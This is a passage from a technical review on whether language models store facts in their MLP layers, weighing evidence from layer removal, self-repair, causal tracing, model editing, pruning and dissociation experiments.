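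When McGrath and colleagues removed an important attention layer, later layers made up part of the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the loss best predicted the size of the response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Both figures are for removed attention layers, so they don't measure how well a model makes up for the loss of an MLP layer.

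Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for removed layers because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from several families of models, this time on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define it as

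self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it was larger than the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Much of self-repair may happen without a backup taking over. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the logit of "Seattle", and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 7. If the attention layer is removed, the MLP layer no longer subtracts 7, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. The model has repaired 70% of the loss without a second copy of the fact. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to a few neurons at a time. For one attention head in Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up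 for at least a tenth of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined.

Normalisation also causes some self-repair. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If the right answer has a logit of 20 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the logit rises by about 0.4, which nearly cancels the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. In one head that Rushing and Nanda studied closely, zeroing shortened the stream on every token they tested. Dropping a layer also zeroes its output, so it should often have the same side effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this as 30% of the head's direct effect in one place and 30% of the self-repair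 in another, and they advise against treating the number as precise.

Blocks also counteract each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring blocks add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each block partly reversed what the previous block had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Unrelated vectors with that many dimensions would have a similarity very close to 0. The MLP layers seem to make most of these corrections. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one block's contribution, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next block partly replaced it, mostly in the earlier part of the network. They warn that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use,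 and that this replacement may have a different cause.

They found no such correction in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues did most of their tracing on a GPT-2 model, while the main layer-dropping experiments used Llama and Mistral models. The two sets of results may therefore come from models that respond differently to losing a layer.

### What small damage leaves open

Because of self-repair, a small drop in performance after removing layers doesn't show that those layers held no facts. When He and colleagues removed 16 of Llama-2-70B's MLP layers, its MMLU score didn't fall. The removed layers may have held none of the facts that MMLU tests, or they may have held facts that other layers also store, or facts whose loss later layers could partly compensate for.

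The same caution applies to attention layers, perhaps more strongly, since the measurements of self-repair come mainly from them. If a model makes up for 70% of a missing attention layer's contribution but much less of a missing MLP layer's, dropping layers will make attention layers look less important than they are. This difference could explain part of the asymmetry in the first premise. To find out, researchers would have to measure self-repair for both kinds of layer in the same models they drop layers from.

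Self-repair doesn't justify ignoring every small effect, though, because it is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if 30% of a large effect remains, it is normally still visible. Dropping many layers at once may also remove the layers that would have compensated for the damage. That could explain why Llama-3-8B loses little performance when 12 attention layers are dropped but collapses on MMLU when 16 are, although accumulated damage would produce much the same pattern.

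The objection doesn't rule out testing whether a damaged model has lost facts, reading or arithmetic, because researchers can do that without knowing where any of them were stored. If a fact has a second copy and the model still produces it, that fact isn't part of the damage, wherever its copies are. It is a mistake, though, to infer from the model's failures what the removed weights contained.

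### Editing where the fact is not

Causal tracing seemed to avoid this problem because Meng and colleagues supported it with editing experiments. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, that should be the best place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction for each fact separately, whereas the earlier comparison had used averages.

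They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back. Then they used ROME to write a false answer into a single MLP layer, and repeated this at nine different depths. They scored each edit as

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

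where both probabilities are those of the false answer. An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 99% scores 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99.

ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J, and MEMIT edits nearby layers. But for many facts the tracing effect peaked well outside that range, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME did no worse on those facts at layer 6, although it should have if tracing shows where to edit. At that layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly better on facts with a smaller tracing effect. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

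Hase and colleagues also found that the layer ROME edited explained, by itself, 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, scores vary little between facts, so tracing has little to predict. The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. The scores for rephrased prompts are more informative, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation. Adding tracing raised that figure only to 30.3%.

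Writing a false fact may be the wrong test, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, each with several editing methods. The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explains, first alone and then together with the tracing effect.

| What the edit should do | ROME, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false answer more likely | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
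| Bring back the answer the model gave under noise | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Produce the true answer even when noise hides the subject | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

Erasing the true answer is the most relevant task here, since knowing where a fact is stored should help in deleting it, but tracing added almost nothing. The largest gain on any task was 3.2 points, on the task most similar to tracing, and even there Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

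The results were similar with GPT-2 XL and with the zsRE questions. They were also no different for the facts, about a tenth of the total, whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. Zeroing MLP outputs at the subject's name predicted where edits would work no better than tracing did, so the failure isn't specific to restoration.

### What the result does to the memory view

To explain their results, Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact at a layer that doesn't store it, not that tracing is worthless. Information about a subject accumulates in the residual stream over many blocks. If the MLP layers around block 18 add "Seattle", a strong enough edit towards "Paris" at layer 6 can still outweigh them. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They call this a hypothesis and admit that it would be surprising, because swapping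 a transformer's layers around usually damages it badly.

A defender of tracing can accept all of this and argue that tracing shows where the model's states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer, and that those places need not match. On average, tracing also picked out the token position where ROME works best, which is the last subject token.

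Defenders can add that Meng and colleagues never claimed each fact was stored in a single layer. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store it equally well. If so, edits should succeed throughout that range. This is a fair reply for the middle layers, but ROME also achieved high rewrite scores when editing layers far outside them.

The override reply protects tracing but weakens the case for the memory view, which had relied on ROME and MEMIT to get from "this layer carries the information" to "this layer's weights hold the fact". If an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, a successful edit can't show that the layer stores it.

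### What would count as storage

If neither removal nor restoration is enough to show where facts are stored, another test is needed. Editing might still qualify with a proper control, such as an equally good attempt to edit a random part of the model.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran that control on a different behaviour, truthful answers to the TruthfulQA questions. In Alpaca-7B, they picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple edit, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, these heads did far better than random ones, as they would if truthfulness were located there. When Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the chosen heads did about as well as tuning the attention layers throughout the model, but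 random sets of 16 often did just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the full tuning.

This experiment concerns attention heads and truthfulness, so it doesn't show that edits to facts in MLP layers would behave the same way. But it exposes a weakness that ROME shares, since a powerful enough search for an output that makes the model produce "Paris" may succeed almost anywhere in the model.

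Transplanting weights would avoid that weakness. A researcher would train one of two copies of a model on a new fact, such as the Harlow Tower being in Leeds, then move a single MLP layer from the trained copy into the untrained one. If the untrained copy then outputs "Leeds" as the tower's location, the information must have come with the layer, because nobody searched for an output that would produce that answer. Both copies have to start from the same weights, or the surrounding layers might not be able to use the moved layer's output.

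In the toy example, a transplant would detect either of the two copies but not the constant, which is correct because both models already have the constant. It would fail on a sequence if training had changed both layers, because moving one layer wouldn't be enough. The book-and-author experiment by Garcia and colleagues was a successful transplant of this general kind, but it used a one-block model whose MLP layer they had already filled with the facts.

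Researchers could also track the weights while a model learns a fact. Training adjusts weights all over the network at once, and many of the changes may have nothing to do with the Harlow Tower, so a better test would be to undo the changes in one layer at a time and see whether "Leeds" disappears while the rest of what the model had learned survives. This is still a removal, and a second copy of the fact could still hide the loss. But it removes only what the layer learned in that period, and leaves in place the constants and grammar that dropping the whole layer would destroy.

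Undoing the changes in one layer tests whether they are necessary for the fact, and transplanting them into the earlier model tests whether they are sufficient. Passing both tests would be much stronger evidence that the layer stores the fact than passing either alone. Even then, the result would apply only to a fact learned late, by a model that was already fluent. Facts learned early in training may be stored elsewhere, since the rest of the network was still changing. In OLMo 7B, for example, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction between neighbouring blocks 5% of the way through training. It had begun to appear by 21% and kept spreading to more blocks afterwards.

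## Whether the dropped layers are the ones causal tracing points to

The fourth premise, that researchers drop the same MLP layers that recall facts, is easier to check than whether those layers store facts, because researchers report where in the network they intervened for both layer removal and causal tracing. The models have different numbers of blocks, so the simplest way to compare locations is by depth as a percentage of the network, with the input at 0% and the output at 100%.

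| Finding | Blocks, counted from zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, best single state | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, best ten MLP layers | about 12 to 21 of 48 | 25–46% |
| Critical MLP layers in GPT-J | 3 to 8 of 28 | 11–32% |
| Last third of the MLP layers, dropped from Llama-2-7B | 21 to 31 of 32 | 66–100% |

The dropped layers don't overlap with the ones causal tracing points to. Llama-2-7B lost 11 points on average when Tyukin and colleagues dropped the last third of its MLP layers, even though it still had every MLP layer at the depths that tracing identifies.

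He and colleagues used a score to choose which layers to drop, and it mostly selects deep layers but spares the last ones. If the eight MLP layers they removed from Mistral-7B were consecutive and ended just below the final layer, the lowest would be at 72% depth. Even with 32 layers removed from Llama-2-70B, the lowest would be at 59%. The actual selections may have gaps, which would put some of the dropped layers lower.

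Deep layers score low because they change the residual stream least. Tyukin and colleagues found one exception in Llama-2, where the last layer changed it most.

The tracing results in the table come from GPT models and the dropping results from Llama and Mistral, so the comparison mixes models. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that blocking early MLP layers substantially reduced factual recall in a Llama model too. A better objection is that the tracing ranges are averages. Hase and colleagues found facts in GPT-J whose tracing effect peaked in layers 16 to 20, 57–75% of the way up, so dropping late layers could remove some of these facts. The average result still gives no reason to expect that dropping late layers would remove most facts.

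### One layer at a time

If causal tracing finds the layers that matter most for facts, dropping those layers should do more damage than dropping late ones. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, removed attention and MLP layers one at a time throughout Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They tested the models on BoolQ, PIQA, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and both ARC question sets.

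Removing one of a few layers near the input could reduce a model to guessing, but removing any other layer did little damage. The critical layers were the attention layer in block 0 and two MLP layers, in blocks 0 and 1 of Llama-3-8B and blocks 0 and 3 of the 70B model. So the worst damage comes from removing layers in the first 6% of the network, before the range that causal tracing identifies.

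A single removal can miss a layer that has a backup, so Zhang and colleagues also estimated each layer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

Shapley value of a layer = weighted average of (score with the layer − score without it), over different sets of other layers

In the earlier example with two copies of "Seattle", dropping either copy alone has no effect. But adding one copy to a model that has neither raises the probability from 10% to 90%, and adding the second changes nothing. Averaged over both orders, each copy gets a value of 40 percentage points. In the real models, the three most valuable layers accounted for 29% of the total in Llama-3-8B and about 37% in the two larger models. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues removed at most four neighbouring layers at once, so they would still miss two copies of a fact ten blocks apart.

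The collapse probably has little to do with facts. Block 1 is also where the massive values appear in Llama-2-7B, and scores collapse even on BoolQ, which supplies a passage to answer from. The effect depends on the model. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) replaced single MLP layers with simple fitted substitutes and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Replacing the MLP layer in block 0 raised perplexity by 76 in a Llama model and 52 in a Pythia model, but only by 2.6 in GPT-2.

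Above the first few blocks, where removal does the most damage depends on the task. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed one whole block at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and three further-trained versions of each. They tested the models on two sets of maths problems and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions without supporting documents.

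Maths accuracy fell by 60–80% when certain blocks were missing: blocks 15 and 18 in Llama, at about 47% and 56% depth, and block 23 in Qwen, at about 82%. The damaged models still wrote fluently. Without block 23, Qwen set up a reading-speed problem correctly but then calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300.

On TriviaQA, no block stood out. The largest losses were between 10% and 30%, with no special dip at the depth where causal tracing finds its effect. Removing single blocks therefore doesn't confirm the location that tracing gives. It doesn't refute the memory view either, because under that view each fact can be spread over many MLP layers.

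Nepal and colleagues also removed only the MLP layer or only the attention layer from the blocks that mattered for maths. Removing the MLP layer accounted for nearly all the damage in Llama's block 18, while both layers contributed in Llama's block 15 and Qwen's block 23. So at least one MLP layer just past the middle of Llama is far more important for maths than for trivia.

The scoring method can also change where the damage appears. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. When they compared the probabilities of given answers, only the earliest blocks seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep blocks also lowered scores substantially. The middle blocks may therefore look robust partly because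 of multiple-choice scoring. But TriviaQA also requires a written answer, and Nepal and colleagues found no critical block for it.

### Groups of layers and kinds of token

Dropping several neighbouring layers should be a better test of facts that are spread across layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed blocks from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24. Block 5, at 21% depth, is within the range that causal tracing points to, and block 15, at 63%, is well above it. Removing either one raised perplexity by a similar amount, 5.1% for block 5 and 5.4% for block 15. Removing both raised it by 11.8%, slightly more than the sum, and removing three blocks raised it by 22.3%. The damage therefore grows faster than the number of blocks removed, but perplexity doesn't separate facts from everything else the model predicts. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses sliding windows of MLP layers to compare the effect on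 factual words with the effect on words such as "the".

The most recent MLP experiment also shows that position in the text can matter as much as the depth of the layers. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) zeroed three MLP layers at a time in Gemma-4, Google's model for text and images, and measured its loss on 80 answers. A higher loss means the model gives the right answer a lower probability. With all layers in place, the loss was about 0.65.

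| MLP layers zeroed | At which tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | image | 1.27 |
| 13–15 | image | 0.66 |
| 19–21 | image | 0.70 |
| 19–21 | text | 1.33 |
| 28–30 | image | 0.61 |
| 40–42 | image | 1.03 |

At image tokens, the middle MLP layers are almost unnecessary, while the early and late ones matter. But zeroing middle layers 19 to 21 at text tokens doubled the loss and made all 80 answers worse. The same MLP layers can therefore seem useless or essential depending on where in the input researchers remove them. The paper zeroed no other group of layers at text tokens alone, so these results can't show whether the middle layers are special for text. The closest comparison with causal tracing would be to drop each MLP layer only at the last subject token.

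### From removal to storage

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues argue that if a model can lose a block and still answer questions, the weights in that block weren't necessary for storing the knowledge behind the answers. They removed whole blocks from Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-2 models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters.

To remove *n* blocks, they looked for the stretch of *n* consecutive blocks that changed the direction of the stream least. For each possible starting block, they compared the vector going in with the vector coming out at the last token:

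distance = arccos(cosine similarity) ÷ π

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged the distance over many texts, removed the stretch of blocks with the smallest average, and connected the blocks on either side. The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper part of the network, but stretches that included the last block changed the stream a lot.

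MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as the researchers removed more blocks, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 45–55% of the blocks in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

The paper's conclusion that knowledge in Llama-2 is probably in the shallow layers fits the location found by causal tracing well. Removing half of Llama-2-70B's blocks, starting just below the last one and working down, leaves the first 39 blocks, which reach 49% depth. That keeps the whole range of depths found by tracing in GPT-2 XL, and MMLU scores collapse at around the point where removing more blocks would start to cut into that range.

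But the same argument fails for the other models. If we remove blocks from the top down, a 35% cut to Mistral-7B reaches only to about 65% depth, and a 25% cut to Phi-2 reaches only to about 75%. Both models already score at chance on MMLU after these cuts, although the blocks at the depths causal tracing points to would be untouched. The Qwen models are harder to compare because some of their shallow blocks also change the residual stream very little. Either these models store knowledge at different depths, or the scores collapse because the cuts damage something other than stored knowledge.

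The experiment provides little evidence about MLP layers in particular, since removing each block also removes an attention layer. "Shallow" also covers everything the pruned model keeps, from the first block to the middle. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether knowledge is in shallow layers, in middle layers or spread out.

They tested whether the deeper blocks matter mainly for long answers by having Llama-2-70B reason in writing before answering MMLU questions. Its score stayed fairly flat as they removed blocks, which counts against the idea that damage builds up over a long answer. Song and colleagues' written-answer results suggest the opposite. They used smaller, newer models, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other, but neither shows how much of the difference comes from the form of the answer.

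### What healing can recover

Gromov and colleagues repaired their pruned models by fine-tuning them on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They used QLoRA, a method that compresses the model's weights to 4-bit numbers and trains only a small set of added weights.

With the carefully chosen stretches of layers removed, healing improved MMLU only modestly, because the score had barely fallen before it collapsed. Healing helped next-token prediction much more. Before healing, prediction collapsed at about the same point as MMLU, but afterwards it worsened slowly and steadily, even past the point where MMLU fell to the level of random guessing.

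A simpler rule gave a more revealing result. It removes the deepest blocks except the last, without checking how much they change the stream. Before healing, Llama-2-70B's MMLU and BoolQ scores fell quickly towards chance. After healing, they were almost as good as when the blocks were chosen carefully. Healing used only a few hundred million tokens of general web text, which are unlikely to have restored lost knowledge of law, medicine and the other MMLU subjects. Most of the knowledge must have stayed in the remaining weights, but the model couldn't use it until the later layers had adapted. For these deep blocks, the drop before healing was therefore mostly general damage.

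Successful healing doesn't show that the removed blocks contained no facts, though. The remaining blocks may have held copies, and MMLU is multiple choice, so a model only has to recognise the right answer. Failed healing wouldn't show that the facts were gone either, because the fine-tuning might be too short to repair the damage.

Perplexity after healing is even harder to interpret without a control, because fine-tuning can lower perplexity when there is no damage to repair. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* gave GPT-2's original MLP layers the same fine-tuning as their replacements, one layer at a time, and perplexity fell by about 20 points. *No Free Swap* corrected for this kind of improvement, which comes from adapting to the new text, and found that 200 steps of light fine-tuning recovered 48–60% of the damage caused by removing blocks from Qwen3-8B.

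The same caution applies to *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), which replaced five MLP layers in the centre of a model with fixed linear maps and fine-tuned the model for 50 steps per layer. Perplexity was 9.3% lower after the first two replacements and exactly at its starting value after all five. The paper concludes that the nonlinear step in these layers was actively harmful, but the extra fine-tuning could explain at least some of the improvement. A linear map can also store some associations, so the result doesn't show that the central MLP layers held no facts.

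### Training with the MLP layers in the middle

All these experiments damage a model that learned to rely on every layer. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this by leaving out some MLP layers before training. They gave some blocks only an attention layer and widened the MLP layers in the others to keep the total number of parameters the same. They placed the wide MLP layers near the input, in the middle or near the output, and varied the share of blocks that had them.

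Concentrating the MLP layers in only 10% or 30% of the blocks usually made the models worse. Spreading them over the middle 70% worked best overall, improving results over a standard model by an average of 3.8% with 285 million parameters and 12 blocks. With 570 million parameters, the improvement was 1.8% with 24 blocks and 3.4% with 40. With 1.2 billion parameters and 40 blocks, it was 1.3%, compared with 0.7% when the MLP layers were in the first 70% of blocks and 0.5% when they were in the last 70%.

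These are relative improvements, so a rise in accuracy from 20.0% to 20.6% would count as 3%. The middle wasn't always the best place to leave out MLP layers. In the smallest model, leaving them out of only the first tenth of the blocks worked better, and in the 40-block model with 570 million parameters, leaving them out of the last tenth worked slightly better.

If models store facts in their middle layers, extra capacity there should help most with factual questions. The 1.2-billion-parameter model's gains weren't specific to those questions. It improved by 3.1% on zsRE's factual questions and by 2.9% in accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its context. LAMBADA perplexity improved by 6.5%, while accuracy on WinoGrande's pronoun questions fell by 1.8%.

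The location isn't very precise either. The middle 70% runs from 15% to 85% depth, so it includes most of the range from tracing and many of the layers that He and colleagues probably removed. Ikeda and colleagues also estimated each MLP layer's importance by dividing the loss equally among the blocks that lacked one. In the 40-block model, the estimate was above average from about 10% to 70% depth. This supports the idea that middle MLP layers are useful, but it doesn't distinguish the place where tracing finds recall from the blocks just above it.

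The study helps explain the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw when they removed MLP layers near the input. A model trained without MLP layers in its first few blocks can do slightly better than a standard one, but a standard model may fail completely if it loses one of those layers after training. Other parts of the model can apparently learn to do the work of these layers if they are absent during training.

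### Fewer directions, better answers

The main dropping experiments remove late MLP layers more than any others, so it matters whether those layers contain facts. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that simplifying them can improve factual answers.

Their method, LASER, starts by writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

W = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + s₃a₃b₃ᵀ + …

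Each piece responds to one direction of the input, b, and writes to one direction of the output, a, with strength s. LASER keeps only the strongest pieces. The best setting for GPT-J on CounterFact kept 1% of the pieces of the first matrix in the last MLP layer, which raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without retraining. Llama-2-7B improved less, from 35.6% to 37.6%, when Sharma and colleagues kept 5% of the pieces of one matrix in block 28 of 32.

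In GPT-J, simplifying early MLP layers did harm, but simplifying layers from around block 20 of 28 (71% depth) onward brought an improvement. Removing a late layer completely could also be better than leaving it unchanged, although keeping its strongest pieces was better still. A layer can't be necessary for answers that improve when it is removed.

Before the change, GPT-J often answered these questions with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weaker pieces instead, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the weaker pieces add noise that hides the right answer. Their suggestion agrees with other findings about late MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues found that such layers usually lower the top answer's score, and Balogh raised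 the probability of the right answer by silencing neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer.

Some of the gain may come from answering in the required form rather than from better recall. GPT-J had to produce the answer as its next token, so "the" counted as wrong even if it could have begun a correct phrase. LASER also raised GPT-J's accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5% at identifying a person's gender from a short biography, a task that supplies the relevant text. But the benefits were greatest for facts that appeared rarely in the training data, which suggests that some weakly learned facts were present but hidden.

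Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ing Through the Drift*, take a different view of the same weights. They treat the neurons in every MLP layer, including late ones, as entries in a table of knowledge. Their method, DART, keeps the neurons that are most active on the current text and switches off the rest:

importance of neuron i = sum of its squared activity over recent tokens

When the topic changed, a pruned model that kept its old selection of neurons began to produce incoherent text, while the unpruned model stayed coherent. DART therefore selects new neurons when it detects a change of topic. The result shows that different topics need different neurons, but incoherent text is a sign of broader damage than missing facts.

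The results on depth are closer to those of Sharma and colleagues. On the marketing questions in MMLU, pruning later MLP layers of Llama-3.2-3B reduced accuracy much less than pruning earlier ones. Marketing is only one subject, but we wouldn't expect this result if the later layers held most of the knowledge these questions test.

The two papers still disagree about what a late MLP layer contributes. Tyagi and colleagues think its active neurons supply knowledge the model needs, while Sharma and colleagues think much of its output interferes with knowledge the model already has. Both could be right about different inputs, since a neuron that helps with one topic may add a wrong answer on another. Applying both methods to the same late layers, with questions that require the model to produce a fact, would show which effect is larger.

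## Whether removing middle MLP layers costs facts more than other abilities

The fifth premise is that removing a model's MLP layers specifically damages its recall of facts. A lower trivia score can't establish this, because a model that no longer writes sensible sentences also fails at trivia. The removal has to harm recall clearly more than other abilities of similar difficulty.

### One selective loss is not enough

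Suppose an intact model scores 60% on both trivia and maths problems, and removing one group of layers lowers trivia to 55% and maths to 15%. This could mean that those layers specialise in maths. It could also mean that every layer does the same general work and maths problems need more of it, in which case removing any group of layers would hurt maths more than trivia.

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, and they look for a double dissociation. This takes two injuries, one that harms ability A and spares ability B, and another that harms B and spares A. In the invented model, it would look like this:

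| Layers removed | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| First group | 55% | 15% |
| Second group | 15% | 55% |

If maths were simply more fragile than trivia, removing the second group couldn't have spared maths, so the two groups must contribute different things. The result would show that the model specifically loses recall, which is all the fifth premise requires, though it wouldn't show where the facts are stored.

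### Factual words and function words

The most direct evidence that middle MLP layers matter for facts comes from *Look Before You Leap*. The researchers took TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly, zeroed seven neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell:

score = log P(answer, intact model) − log P(answer, damaged model)

A score of 0 means that nothing changed. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that the answer became ten times less likely.

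They tried five overlapping windows of layers. The damage was greatest at layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B (38–59% of the model's depth) and Qwen2.5-7B (43–68%), and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B (63–84%), though it was more evenly spread in Qwen. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to depths of 25–46%, so the Llama and Qwen windows only partly overlap with that range, and the Mistral window is entirely above it. At least in Mistral, the layers that matter most on this measure are probably among those that He and colleagues dropped.

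The researchers started the search at layer 8 because they expected earlier layers to handle general language processing, which would have confounded the measure. That is reasonable, but the peaks are therefore only the highest among the layers they tried. In Llama, the excluded layers make up the first quarter of the network, which includes most of the range that tracing found critical in GPT-J.

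To test whether the damage was selective, the researchers sorted the words of correct responses into answers, names, numbers and function words such as "the" and "of". Removing the peak window greatly lowered the probability of the factual words but hardly changed the probability of the function words.

Function words are a poor control because they are so easy to predict that even broad damage can look like a selective loss of facts. In the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", an intact model might give "of" a probability of 98% and "Seattle" 90%. A damaged model that has kept only basic grammar might still give "of" 95%, but "Seattle" only 1%. The log-probability then falls by 0.03 for "of" and by 4.5 for "Seattle".

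The same damaged model would do just as badly on any other word that grammar doesn't determine. Suppose a story says that a woman called Ingrid is alone in the house, and later that someone knocked and Ingrid opened the door. The probability the model gives to the second "Ingrid" might also fall from 90% to 1%, although no stored fact is involved. The general-processing view therefore predicts the result about as well as the memory view does, especially since removing a model's super weight raises the probability it gives to common words.

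A fair control would use words that are as hard to guess from the preceding few words as "Seattle" but can be worked out from the prompt, such as a character's name or the answer to a sum. *Look Before You Leap* has no such control. The researchers also chose each window because removing it harmed answers the most, not because it harmed answers more than it harmed other words.

Another of their findings makes the measure look less specific to facts. In TruthfulQA answers that a judge had marked as wrong, the false words had unusually high scores more often than the other words did. The memory view can explain this if the model has stored a false association, but we would also expect it if the score were high for any specific word that grammar doesn't determine, true or false.

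### What the size of the fall suggests

An appendix compares MLP layers with attention layers, using the same sliding windows:

| Layers zeroed | Fall in log-probability of factual answers | Gap between factual and function words |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 9.588 | 9.851 |
| Attention | 3.859 | 7.055 |
| Both | 8.437 | 9.815 |

Removing MLP layers hurts answers about two and a half times as much as removing attention layers on this logarithmic scale. The ratio is only 1.4 for the gap between factual and function words, which is the closest measure of selectivity here. The comparison also has the same problem as the dropping experiments, because an MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B has about four times as many weights as an attention layer.

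A fall of 9.588 makes an answer about 15,000 times less likely. This seems too much for forgetting alone. If a model forgot where the Space Needle is but still knew that the answer was a city, it could guess evenly among a thousand cities and still give "Seattle" 0.1%, a fall of about 6.9 from near certainty. A fall of 9.6 suggests that the model has often lost track of what kind of answer the question calls for. (A few extreme cases can pull up an average of logarithms, so this may not be true of the typical question.)

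Removing the attention layers along with the MLP layers did slightly less harm to the answers than removing the MLP layers alone. If the only problem were missing information, removing more layers shouldn't help. One possible explanation is that the attention layers add misleading information when the stream is abnormal.

### Trivia survives where maths fails

The single-block removals by Nepal and colleagues point in the opposite direction, since they cost at most 10–30% on TriviaQA but 60–80% on maths at the critical blocks. (The trivia figure presumably leaves out the first blocks, since the models couldn't write coherent text without them.)

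These trivia losses come from removing whole blocks. Removing only a block's MLP layer would probably do no more damage in most cases, but the appendix to *Look Before You Leap* shows that removing one layer from each of several blocks can do more damage than removing those blocks entirely. The trivia losses therefore make it unlikely that any single MLP layer outside the first blocks is critical for recalling facts in general, but they leave open whether several neighbouring MLP layers are critical together.

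*Look Before You Leap* identifies layers 12 to 18 as the most important for facts in Llama. The same model's critical blocks for maths, 15 and 18, are both in that window, and in block 18 the MLP layer accounted for nearly all the damage. Removing the window would therefore almost certainly ruin Llama's maths too, so calling these layers factual reflects only which ability the researchers measured.

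In Qwen, by contrast, the critical block for maths is 23, well above the window from 12 to 18 where removing MLP layers did the most harm to factual answers. This hints at a double dissociation, but only weakly, because the factual damage was spread over many layers and neither study tested maths after removing layers 12 to 18.

The trivia test is also easier for a damaged model to pass than the maths test. Nepal and colleagues counted a trivia response as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, while one wrong step can spoil a maths solution. If damage makes a model get each step wrong one time in ten, it will get an eight-step solution right only 43% of the time. Maths scores could therefore fall further than trivia scores even if each step were damaged no more than each fact.

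A later study by the same group at New York University Abu Dhabi removes this complication. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single blocks near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered the accuracy and the probability of the right answer. Errors could not build up over a chain of steps because only the first token counted, so the model had become worse at arithmetic itself.

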